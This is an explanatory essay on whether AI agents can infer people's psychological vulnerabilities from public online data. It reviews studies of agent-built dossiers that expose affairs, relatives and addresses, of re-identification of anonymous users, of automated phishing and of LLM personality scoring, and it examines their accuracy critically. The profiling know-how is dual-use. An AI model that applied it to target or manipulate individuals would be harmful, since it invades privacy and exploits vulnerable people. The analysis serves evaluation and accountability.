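# Can AI agents identify psychological vulnerabilities in individuals, and how much human validation is still needed?

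## What counts as identifying a psychological vulnerability

Psychological profiling from digital traces means inferring what a person is like, or what they are going through, from what they and others have put online. For most of its history, it took a research team, a large dataset and a statistical model built for the purpose. An AI agent can now do much of that work alone. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as searching and reading pages, without a person directing each step. The result is a profile, which is the set of collected facts and inferred attributes that a system holds about one person. Some profiles include a judgement about the person's psychological vulnerabilities, which are traits, passing states or life circumstances that make someone easier to harm or to influence against their interests.

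Suppose a woman named Marta mentions a divorce, a credit card debt and several late nights when she wished she had someone to talk to, all in public posts over one spring. An agent reads the posts and reports that she is emotionally vulnerable and easy to influence. Most readers would find that plausible of nearly anyone in her position. To identify a vulnerability, the agent would have to show that the debt is Marta's and not, say, her sister's, and that the lonely posts reflect more than a bad fortnight. It would also have to show that Marta responds differently from other people when somebody tries to influence her, which can't be determined from her posts.

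### Traits, states and circumstances

Divorce and debt are life circumstances, which Marta or a public record can confirm. Her loneliness on a particular night is a passing state, but if it has lasted twenty years, it is closer to a trait. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, make the same distinction between stable and momentary characteristics. They call a person vulnerable when either kind makes it particularly difficult to choose autonomously and to act with the consequences in mind. Under that definition, Marta's debt would count only if it affected her state of mind.

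Traits and states need different ground truth, meaning the independent measurement used to score a system's output. A questionnaire can measure a trait, and the answer will probably still hold next year. A state needs measuring while it lasts, so a questionnaire that Marta fills in during June is poor evidence about a post from March. In their review of the research, Strümke and colleagues found that states are also harder for machines to recognise than traits. They add that no single behaviour marks a vulnerability and that vulnerability depends on context. A claim that someone is vulnerable is therefore incomplete unless it names a setting. Their examples pair each condition with one, such as low mood with shopping as compensation, or heightened risk-taking with online gambling.

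Regulators define vulnerability differently. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), written for British financial firms, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. It names four drivers of vulnerability: health, life events, resilience and capability. *Vulnerability characteristics and drivers*, a page from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, lists relationship breakdown as one of the life events, so Marta's divorce already puts her at increased risk. This definition covers many people. The FCA found that 53% of adults showed some characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020, though it says that not all such customers will come to harm. A system that labelled every adult vulnerable at that time would have been right more than half the time without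 reading any of their posts.

European law is narrower. The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, over-indebtedness may qualify even when it is temporary. Loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it, though a separate ban on manipulative techniques may still cover its exploitation. So this ban might cover exploitation of Marta's debt, but not of her sleepless nights. For the ban to apply, the AI system must also be on the market or in use, have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

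*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) proposes that everyone has an ordinary level of vulnerability to manipulation, and that a personal trait, a circumstance or an unequal relationship can each add a layer on top. On this view, a system has identified a vulnerability only if it has found a layer that most people lack, since everyone can be manipulated to some degree.

### Vulnerability, susceptibility and leverage

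Vulnerability is often confused with susceptibility, which is how likely a given person is to respond to a given attempt at influence. Susceptibility can be measured only by observing how the person responds. Suppose a lender sends the same offer of an expensive loan to Marta, who has had a bad loan before, and to her cheerful, solvent neighbour. Marta deletes the offer and the neighbour signs. Marta had the vulnerability, but her neighbour was susceptible to that offer on that day.

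People who build profiling tools have sometimes assumed that personality traits correspond to particular vulnerabilities. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes a framework in which Uebelacker and Quiel link personality traits to principles of persuasion, for instance by treating extraverts as more open to social proof (doing what others do). They drew these links from earlier literature and proposed them as theory. A system that correctly infers someone's extraversion and then looks up the matching weakness in such a framework has measured at most their extraversion and has not tested whether they are more open to social proof.

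Leverage is a fact that gives someone power over a person regardless of that person's psychology, such as a debt or a relative at risk. A secret affair is the standard example, since even a calm and well-adjusted person can be blackmailed over one. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and it occasionally recovered evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. These findings are alarming, but they are evidence of leverage and exposure and reveal little about anyone's mind. The same fact can be both leverage and a psychological vulnerability. For example, Marta's debt gives her creditor leverage, and it is also a vulnerability if the strain clouds her judgement.

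### The chain of five claims

When somebody says that an AI system has identified a person's psychological vulnerability and can use it, they are making five claims at once:

1. The facts are right. Marta is divorced and does owe money.
2. The inference is right. She is lonely to a degree that an independent measure would confirm.
3. The inference predicts a response. People whom the system calls lonely react differently to some attempt at influence from people whom it does not.
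4. Acting on the inference works better than a generic approach that ignores the profile.
5. The advantage holds outside the laboratory, with people who have not volunteered for a study.

Each claim needs its own test. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) tested three of the five on the same system, a pipeline of language-model agents run on the public data of real participants. The pipeline scored 97.3% for extracting facts, on a measure called F1 that is explained below, and its inferred attributes scored 4.73 out of 5. In the test of response, it predicted how each participant would rank a set of personalised engagement options, and its predictions matched the participants' actual choices significantly above chance.

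These results use three different scales, and the last, "significantly above chance", is by far the weakest claim. It means that luck is an unlikely explanation for the match, but a predictor can meet that standard and still be wrong about a great many individuals. Casoria and Romano themselves also describe the test as indirect. Participants ranked options rather than handing over money or a password. The 97.3% figure alone would therefore give a reader the wrong idea of how well the system predicts behaviour.

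Errors also accumulate from facts to inference to prediction. If the facts are right in 90% of profiles, the inference is right in 90% of those, and the prediction is right in 90% of the remainder, then all three are right in about 73% of profiles.

It is easy to confuse predicting a response with beating a generic approach. Suppose an evening school advertises a course with the promise of new friends. Of 100 people whom a system has flagged as lonely, 20 sign up, compared with 10 of 100 others, so the flag predicts a response. But if a plain discount would bring in 25 from each group, the school would do better to skip the profiling, and only a trial with a generic comparison would have shown this. As for the last claim, volunteers in a study have agreed to take part, and they usually know that nothing bad will happen to them. Outside a study, a message has to get past spam filters, suspicion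 and the advice of friends.

A successful phishing attack does not show that the profile behind it was accurate. Casoria and Romano note that Heiding and colleagues automated personalised phishing, from researching the target to writing the message, and got as many clicks as human experts did, but validated the profiles only by the attack's success. People may have clicked because the message was well written, even if the profile was wrong.

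### From Facebook Likes to agents

Researchers were inferring psychological traits from language before social media existed. Strümke and colleagues cite a 1982 study that classified patients with depression and paranoia by analysing their speech. Work on online data took off in 2013, when Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed that a model could infer personal traits from Facebook Likes. Others did the same with status updates and browsing histories. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) describes how researchers collected the online behaviour of many people who had also taken a personality test, then trained an algorithm to predict their scores. Park and colleagues applied this method to the language of posts and approached or surpassed the accuracy of human judges working from limited cues. From 2014, researchers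 also built models to distinguish users with a diagnosed disorder, such as depression, from users without one. Many of these studies had no clinical diagnoses and used characteristic online behaviour as a substitute. In 2019, Ernala and colleagues found that models built on such substitutes generalised poorly. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the platforms restricted access to their data. Language models then removed the need for task-specific training. Peters and Matz gave Facebook status updates to a model without such training, and its personality estimates correlated with test scores about as well as those of earlier, purpose-built systems.

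Older tools scored a dataset that somebody had already assembled, usually from one platform, on a fixed scale. An agent can start with a person and a question, then search for information and decide what to read next. When Paleka and colleagues had agents answer intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, the agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read a dossier on themselves rated it highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work needed to produce it was 30 hours, which nobody would have spent on Marta before. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats automated profiling as a separate risk that stems from the models' autonomy and would remain even if they had been trained on no private data.

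Most of this new power applies to the first claim in the chain. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) models how a stranger might gather and repurpose information that people published for harmless reasons. It measures the profiler's success by the number, accuracy and sensitivity of the facts found, but not by whether anybody could use them to influence the person. Older models learned from test scores, so they came with a measure of their error. When an agent writes "she is isolated and craves approval", that sentence has no error rate, and somebody has to measure one.

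### Human validation and human review

"A human checked it" can refer to validation or review. Human validation measures a system's accuracy by testing its outputs against human judgement or human outcomes. For example, if 200 volunteers read their own profiles and 180 find the main conclusion correct, that gives an accuracy figure of 90%. Human review is a person checking a particular output before anyone acts on it, such as a bank employee reading and approving one person's profile.

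Measured accuracy and an employee's approval can't replace each other. An employee who knows the system is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether it is wrong about Marta. The employee's approval is no evidence of the system's accuracy unless someone later finds out the truth about Marta and records it. Casoria and Romano provide for both, since they scored their pipeline on participants' own data and intend its output to support a human analyst. They also report very high agreement among experts (0.92, where 1 is perfect) on a list of 38 capabilities used in this kind of intelligence work, but this human check has no bearing on whether any profile is true.

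### The numbers used to report accuracy

Marengo and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rate the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of posts. The combined ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaire answers at between 0.18 and 0.31, depending on the trait, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two sets of scores rise in perfect step. The correlation was lowest for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, which is the trait closest to what people usually mean by emotional vulnerability. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means the models would correctly pick the more neurotic of two users about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Part of the shortfall may be due to the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. Both models are also now old.

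The usual measures for yes-or-no findings are based on counts. Suppose 16 of 100 people have serious debts, and a system flags 10 people, 8 of them correctly.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Of the people flagged, how many are in debt? | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Of the people in debt, how many did the system flag? | 8 of 16 (50%) |
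| Specificity | Of the people not in debt, how many did it leave alone? | 82 of 84 (98%) |

Computer scientists tend to use the terms precision and recall for what clinicians tend to call positive predictive value and sensitivity. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 62%. Accuracy, the share of all 100 people whom the system got right, is 90% in this example, but a system that never flagged anybody would score 84%. Precision drops as the vulnerability gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

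### Who wants to know, and how wrong they can afford to be

Which of these numbers matters depends on who is using the profiles. A fraudster who sends a thousand cheap messages can be wrong about 990 people and still profit, so low precision matters little. An intelligence service approaches few people and may expose itself with one bad approach, so it needs to be right about the individual. It may also care more about leverage than about personality. For advertisers, a small average gain over a generic advertisement, spread across millions of people, can cover the cost of targeting even if the profile of any one of them is mostly guesswork.

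Platforms have similar reasons, and *Profiling for Pennies* lists personalised recommendations among the motives for enriching user profiles with outside data. Strümke and colleagues recount that in 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document describing models for identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". This is good evidence that a platform wanted such an assessment and had built something to produce it, but not that the teenagers the models picked out really felt that way.

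Clinicians can tolerate much less error, because a missed case may leave a patient without help and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. Ernala and colleagues cautioned against using models built on stand-in signals for any clinical decision. The FCA expects banks to be able to spot signs of vulnerability so that they can treat customers well, but how much error is tolerable depends on what a bank does with the flag. If the bank uses it to offer support, a mistake about Marta leads to one unnecessary phone call. The same mistake does her much more harm if the bank uses the flag to turn down her loan application, and she may never learn why she was refused.

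## Checking the facts an agent collects about a person

The first claim in the chain is that the facts are right. Every statement in a profile has to be true and about the right person, not a namesake or a relative. An agent can produce dozens of these statements within minutes, so anyone who relies on them needs to know how often they are wrong and how to find the wrong ones.

### The mass profiling study

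The abstract of the study by Paleka and colleagues, which appeared on 1 December 2026, gives no sample sizes or error rates. Antipov (2026) reported most of those figures in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* for a Russian security news site, and *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, adds a few more.

To compare the agent with professionals, the researchers hired three private investigators. Both sides got the same 88 questions about seven volunteers' family ties, romantic relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Their investigations took about four hours and cost $284 on average, and they answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78% and correctly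 answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators got right.

So "matching professional investigators" means getting a little over half of the answers right. The 78% is more impressive, but it still leaves about 19 questions without a correct answer, and whether those were blanks or confident mistakes matters a great deal to anyone relying on the answers. The sample is also so small that, with about 13 questions per volunteer, one person with an unusually rich or poor online record could move the total by as much as 14 percentage points. Antipov also notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that exist only offline, which put them at a disadvantage.

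The researchers also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read all of theirs and filled in a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to discover. The estimate of 30 hours of human work came from these volunteers, and 12% of them doubted that a specialist could have compiled so much at all. 爱范儿 multiplies the 30 hours by the investigators' rate to get about $2,200, or 22 times the price of a dossier. That comparison is weaker than the one with the investigators because it relies on time estimates from people who don't investigate for a living.

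Nearly 97% of these volunteers found at least one error. This is compatible with a rating of 8.2, because a long document can be mostly right and still be almost certain to contain a mistake. In a detailed analysis of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false, and about another 2% could not be judged with confidence. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, then a document of *n* statements is free of error with a probability of 0.97 to the power *n*. For 115 statements, that probability is 3%. If a dossier makes one statement every 25 words, it contains about 500 statements, of which about 15 are false. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that were assessed could have done serious harm. That would be about two of the 15, and nothing on the page would distinguish them from the rest.

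These figures are about facts. The agent worked out that one volunteer's two relationships had overlapped, that another was related to a senior military officer, which the family had not made public, and that a third had a relative in a psychiatric institution. One dossier included a father who had disappeared years before, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Over a quarter of the volunteers (27%) thought the information in their dossier could do serious harm, though this concerns leverage and exposure rather than anyone's psychology.

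Two features of the design probably make the agent look more accurate than it is. It started with a name and enough other information to tell the volunteer apart from namesakes, so the study is a weak test of how often an agent picks the wrong person at the outset. The accuracy rating also comes only from the 89 people who finished reading their dossiers. The other 50 or so may have been busy, or their dossiers may have been duller or worse.

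### Attributes that nobody stated

Some of the facts in a profile are inferred and don't appear on any page. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023, in *Beyond Memorization*, that a language model can infer personal attributes from posts that never mention them. *Profiling for Pennies* repeats their best-known example. A blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after coming home from school. The inference is that the blogger is a woman of 45 to 50 living in Melbourne, because hook turns are a peculiarity of Melbourne's roads, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990.

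The inference is good, but any step of it could be wrong, and no page exists that would settle the matter. The blogger might be a man shopping for his wife, a younger person who saw the series in repeats, or a teacher, who also comes home from school.

*Profiling for Pennies* sorts personal information by how much work it takes to obtain. Anyone can find direct identifiers, such as an email address, by searching. Contextually inferred information, such as a blogger's age, requires understanding a single text. The study uses the term "aggregated mosaic information" for facts that appear in no single source and emerge only when someone combines several. In one case, the study's agent combined a volunteer's posts to infer a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and, from restaurant visits, the volunteer's approximate wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it. Inferring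 wealth this way is the least reliable of the three methods, though, because someone running up credit card debt might also post about frequent expensive dinners, and an agent could mistake that person for a wealthy one.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues present AutoProfiler, an agent framework that collects a pseudonymous user's public posts and extracts sensitive attributes from them. Researchers in this field often test on synthetic people. This makes the right answers certain, but the profiles contain only the clues that somebody thought to include, and real people are more complicated.

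*Profiling for Pennies* reports two tests on real people. In the first, the researchers took 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference and checked by hand every item returned by each system, including the study's own agent, IcebergExplorer. A fact counted as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person.

| Set-up | Facts per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
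| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 71% |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning | 16.9 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro inside IcebergExplorer | 95.9 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 inside IcebergExplorer | 100.7 | 79% |
| Meta AI in deep-research mode | 18.1 | under 1% |

These models are old now, and newer ones will have different accuracy rates, but accuracy probably still depends on the set-up. The same Gemini model's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% when the researchers put it inside an agent that filtered what it read and reconciled conflicting evidence. An accuracy figure for one product therefore doesn't establish the accuracy of another, even if both use the same model. The human experts found far fewer facts than the best agent but made no mistakes, whereas about seven of the agent's 96 facts were wrong.

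In the second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked every item about themselves. They confirmed 92% of the facts, close to the extraction score of Casoria and Romano's pipeline, though the measures differ. They confirmed only 70% of the links and 60% of the photographs. In the test on conference authors, accuracy averaged across the base models ranged from 52% in the worst category of information to 100% in the best, so an overall average may not reflect the accuracy for a particular kind of fact.

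### How errors arise and how they show

The most damaging error is to merge two people into one. Moody (2026) describes a similar error involving companies, in which a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI-written search summaries tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to the court, the system had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Checking the sources can expose a mistake like this, made in writing the text, but may not expose one made in the search. Suppose another Marta in the same town went bankrupt in 2019, and an agent files her court record under our Marta's name. The link works and the record is genuine and supports the statement word for word, but it belongs to the other Marta. The error shows up, if at all, as a contradiction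 elsewhere, such as two addresses in the same month or a job that began before she left school.

Linking an anonymous account to a named person carries the same risk. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues had an agent re-identify users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a public set of 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists. Press accounts of the interview result disagree. CyberScoop reports 9 correct identifications out of 125 (7%), while The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports at least 9 out of 33 people analysed (27%). iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports that the researchers project roughly 35% recall at 90% precision for a pool of a million candidates. Out of 100 people who are in the pool, the agent would correctly name about 35 and attach about four wrong names, and anything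 it went on to collect under those four names would be about somebody else.

Outdated facts are more common in ordinary life and easier to catch. Web archives and mirror sites keep old versions of pages long after their owners have changed or deleted them, so an agent may record Marta's former marriage, address and employer as current. IcebergExplorer replaces a stored fact when it finds newer evidence and deletes it when evidence refutes it, but this helps only if the newer evidence is online. Evidence of a divorce may not be, because people announce divorces less readily than weddings. One sign of an outdated fact is a present-tense statement whose source has an old date or none.

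When an agent invents a detail, the link it gives usually doesn't open or leads to a page without the claim. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, found it difficult to tell invention from lesser faults. Their agent compiles career dossiers on medical researchers for a university programme that has to report on them, and two staff members check every finding. A dead link may mean that the agent made up the address or that a real page has since disappeared. A claim that its source doesn't support may be invented or may exaggerate something true. The staff sensibly reject the finding in either case, so rejected findings can't all be counted as hallucinations.

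Jokes are harder to catch, because the source does contain the words. If Marta writes that she would sell a kidney to clear her credit card, an agent may record that she is desperate for money, and a checker who opens the post will find the sentence. In the nearest case in the study by Paleka and colleagues, a family had set up a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent took it for the profile of the volunteer's sister. The name, photographs and relatives on such a page can all be consistent. A checker can usually recognise a joke from the replies, the writer's other posts and the lack of any trace of the supposed fact elsewhere. A statement that rests on one informal post is suspect even without other signs of a joke.

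Facts about people who post little are harder to check because an agent has less to compare them with. *Profiling for Pennies* used conference authors in its first test because their public records are so full, and half of the main participants in its user study were scholars, so the researchers treat the exposure they measured as a possible upper bound. A thin record should produce a short profile. If the profile of someone who posts little is as rich as everyone else's, the extra detail may come from relatives' posts, from a namesake or from what is typical of people of that age and job. An agent can also treat a lack of records as evidence, although many real achievements never reach the web. That may be why one volunteer's dossier suggested, without foundation, that the volunteer had exaggerated personal achievements. The volunteer remarked that such an accusation could end a career.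 Arvan and colleagues have their agent mark every part of a dossier as found, confirmed absent, or searched and empty, so that an empty search isn't mistaken for confirmed absence.

### Tracing a statement to its source

The first step in checking a profile is to break it into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "Marta has been struggling with credit card debt since her divorce" contains at least four claims: she is divorced, she owes money on a card, the debt began after the divorce, and she finds it hard to pay. A single post may support the claim that she owes money on a card but none of the others.

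Next, the checker establishes whose pages these are. The system of Arvan and colleagues uses a set of identifying pages to determine which scholar a dossier describes, so an error in that set affects every grant and publication that depends on it. For Marta, the checker needs something besides her name that ties each account to her, such as a link from a page that is certainly hers. If an account fails this test, the checker removes every statement that depends on it, however well sourced.

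Then the checker opens the source of each statement and reads the passage, because the agent may have made the mistake when summarizing the page. The date and kind of source also matter. Arvan and colleagues specified a preferred source for each type of finding: the funder's own record for a grant, the official register for a clinical trial, and the news outlet's own page for press coverage. Their results suggest that checking sources is most of the work. At least one of the two reviewers rejected 93 of 507 findings about ten scholars. The main fault was a weak source in 33 of those cases, a missing source in eight, and a link that was broken or led to the wrong page in four. Another 16 overstated the scholar's part in something real. The reviewers disagreed on whether to keep 62 findings, even though they had the same sources open and the scholars' careers were well indexed.

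A statement can be true even if the link cited for it is bad. The volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* confirmed many more of the facts than of the links, so a checker who finds a useless link should look for a better source before removing the statement. Several sources are stronger than one only if they are independent, so three sites that copied the same old directory entry count as one. Agents can do some of this comparison themselves. 爱范儿 describes a trial in which one volunteer planted harmless falsehoods online, including a changed birth year and a paper acknowledgment thanking an invented girlfriend. The agent noted in its finished dossier that the person seemed to be engaged in deliberate mild obfuscation, and it used only 5% more of its budget because of the girlfriend. But this was one person, with a long record for the false details to contradict. If the invented girlfriend had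 been half of what was online about him, the agent would have had much less reason to doubt that she existed.

No source directly states an inferred fact, so the checker has to find the evidence behind it and then judge whether that evidence supports it. The Melbourne blogger's posts are easy to verify, but the checker also has to estimate how many of the people who could have written them are not women aged 45 to 50. Marta's difficulty in paying is also an inference. Her card balance is not in any public register, so unless she or her bank confirms it, a checker can certify only that she wrote about a debt on a certain date.

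## Checking what an agent infers about personality and mental state

Even if a checker has confirmed every fact in Marta's profile, no web page can settle whether she is anxious, lonely and eager for approval, as the profile also says. Somebody has to compare that description with an independent measurement of her. Researchers who have done this with large groups have mostly used questionnaires on the Big Five, the traits psychologists use most widely to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

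### How a language model produces a trait score

A language model can score personality without the special training that older systems needed, which researchers call zero-shot inference. In their study of Italian Facebook users, Marengo and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a short description of each trait, a year of one person's posts and a scale from 1 to 7. The models were given no examples of people with known scores, so they had to rely on associations from their general training text, in which people who write about parties presumably tend to be described as outgoing.

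A model generates a score as it does any other text, by producing a likely continuation, so it may give the same person a 5 today and a 4 tomorrow. Marengo and colleagues therefore repeated every request ten times and averaged the answers. For conscientiousness, a single answer from GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.64 to 0.70, where 1 would mean the same answer every time. Averaging ten answers raised this to about 0.95, a benefit an agent doesn't get if it judges a person only once.

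The researchers then compare the scores with the questionnaire. A correlation shows whether the model puts people in roughly the right order, but a model can do that and still get everyone's level wrong. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had GPT-4o read essays by 2,347 psychology students. On a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, the students' average neuroticism was −0.01 by their own answers and 0.38 by the model's estimates. Someone who saw only the model's score would have taken an ordinary student for a highly neurotic one. The students had spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came to mind, which probably makes most people sound anxious.

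Some measures also make a weak system look strong. Marengo and colleagues report that the combined ratings had 57% less squared error for neuroticism than random guesses across the scale. But the same ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the users' own answers, so giving all 1,214 users the average score would have worked about as well. A percentage like this means little unless the comparison is with the average score rather than random guesses.

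The 0.13 is lower than the 0.18 given earlier for the same study because the earlier figure is corrected for measurement error in the questionnaire. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which was 0.53 for the two questions on neuroticism, and 0.13 / √0.53 is 0.18. The corrected figure estimates how well the ratings would match a questionnaire with no measurement error, so the shortness of the real one can't explain why 0.18 is so low. The uncorrected correlations for the five traits range from 0.13 to 0.23.

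### What to compare the score with

A questionnaire records how people see themselves. It is a reasonable way to check a model's claim that Marta worries a lot, since she knows her own worries best. It works less well for traits that people don't notice in themselves or would rather hide. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, point out that self-reports depend on self-insight and are prone to biased answers. For similar reasons, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, say that their models predict self-reported scores rather than measure personality itself. If a model rates Marta as disagreeable and she rates herself as kind, the model is marked wrong, even if her sister would agree with it.

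Ratings by acquaintances can help in such a case. Marta's friends and colleagues know whether she is talkative, unreliable or rude, though they may know nothing about her sleepless nights. If she chooses the raters, she will probably choose people who like her. There also isn't always a questionnaire designed for acquaintances. According to *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* (2026), researchers studying narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy have usually adapted the self-report questions ad hoc, without good evidence that the adapted versions work.

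A clinical interview is the best standard for checking a claim about a disorder. A trained clinician asks about particular symptoms, how long they have lasted and how much they interfere with daily life. This can establish whether Marta has a depressive disorder, but if she doesn't, she may still be lonely. An interview also costs far more per person than a questionnaire, so samples tend to be small.

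Later behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Marta. If a system predicts in March that she is heading for a crisis and she sees a doctor in June, the visit is some evidence for the prediction, but she may have gone about a back problem. Most behaviour has many possible causes, so researchers need to record predictions about many people in advance and compare them with the outcomes to learn much about the underlying trait or state.

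Some studies instead use human readers as the standard. Marengo and colleagues cite work by Settanni and colleagues in which language models agreed strongly with human evaluators who sorted people by their need for mental health care. This agreement is useful if the aim is to replace the evaluators, but it is weaker evidence about the people themselves, because the models and the evaluators may misread the same text in the same way.

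### Social media posts

The two models that Marengo and colleagues tested agreed with each other much more than with the users' questionnaire scores. For extraversion, the models' ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other and at 0.23 with the questionnaire. For neuroticism, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.13. The models evidently detect something consistent in the posts, but much of their agreement may come from shared assumptions about how an extravert or a worrier writes. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first one's reading of Marta.

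The researchers also had the models rate each user separately on two consecutive years of posts. The two years' ratings correlated at between 0.44 and 0.60, depending on the trait. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in personality, but adults' personalities usually change slowly, so much of it probably reflects what people happened to post about. The combined neuroticism ratings matched the questionnaire slightly better when they were based on posts from the earlier year (0.13) than on posts from the year just before the questionnaire (0.09), perhaps because the users had posted more in the earlier year.

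In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz, whose work started much of this research, used the 200 most recent status updates of 1,000 Facebook users. Their questionnaire had 100 questions, ten times as many as the Italian one. In the study's 2023 preprint, the correlation between inferred and questionnaire scores, averaged across the five traits, was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Piastra and Catellani found weaker correlations using the Twitter messages of 294 people. The highest was 0.26, for neuroticism, and the correlation for openness was slightly below zero.

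### Interviews and life stories

Posts are short, and people write them for an audience. Interviews give a model more to work with, but this has helped less than one might expect. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) analysed interviews with 102 people, who all answered the same five questions, including ones about a recent difficulty and how they had coped. GPT-4o's correlations ranged from −0.06 for conscientiousness to 0.18 for agreeableness. In a sample of this size, none is clearly different from zero.

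The researchers removed punctuation and common words before the models read the text, which may have contributed to the poor results. Lists of common words typically include "I", "was" and "not", so "I was not afraid" would be reduced to "afraid" if the researchers used such a list. When they had the models fill in the questionnaire on each person's behalf and then calculated the traits from the answers, the average scores were closer to the participants' own for most traits. But a group average can be right even when every individual score is wrong, so this doesn't show that the models judged any individual more accurately.

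Zhu and colleagues (2026) pooled interviews with 518 people, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, from five earlier projects. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. GPT-5 mini, with no special training, predicted personality scores hardly better than chance, and asking it to reason step by step barely changed the result. The researchers then fine-tuned another model, GPT-4.1 mini, by training it further on the interviews and questionnaire scores of about 414 participants. When they tested it on the remaining 104, the correlation between its predictions and the questionnaire scores reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

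These correlations are high, but pooling the five projects makes them hard to interpret. Each project asked different questions, so firefighters talked about firefighting. If firefighters also rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, the fine-tuned model could have scored well just by recognising who was a firefighter and giving the typical firefighter's score. Correlations within each group would show whether this happened. Zhu and colleagues warn that the results may not hold equally well in any single population.

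Hussain and colleagues used life stories from a more uniform group, about 1,400 people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area. Participants described their lives in chapters, starting at age 18, and answered a 240-item personality questionnaire. The researchers split each transcript into overlapping passages and trained a small language model to predict the questionnaire scores from them. They then trained a second network to combine the passages, giving more weight to the informative ones. R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for, was 0.52 for neuroticism, 0.50 for extraversion, 0.43 for agreeableness and 0.30 for the other two traits.

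An R² of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72, which would be remarkable for neuroticism, but there are reasons to wait for a replication. Five existing models that the researchers trained on the same interviews reached only 0.01 to 0.25. For some variants of their own system, the researchers report both a positive R² and an error larger than the total variation in the scores, which can't both be correct. *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews*, which draws on the same collection of interviews, reports correlations above 0.40, still much better than any result from Facebook posts.

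The table gives the correlations for each trait. The Hussain figures are square roots of R², and the fine-tuned result is from the second of two training runs.

| Study | Text | Model | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Piastra and Catellani | Student essays | GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
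| Piastra and Catellani | Twitter messages | GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Zhu, Jin and Coifman | Interviews | GPT-4o | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-5 mini | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | −0.14 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
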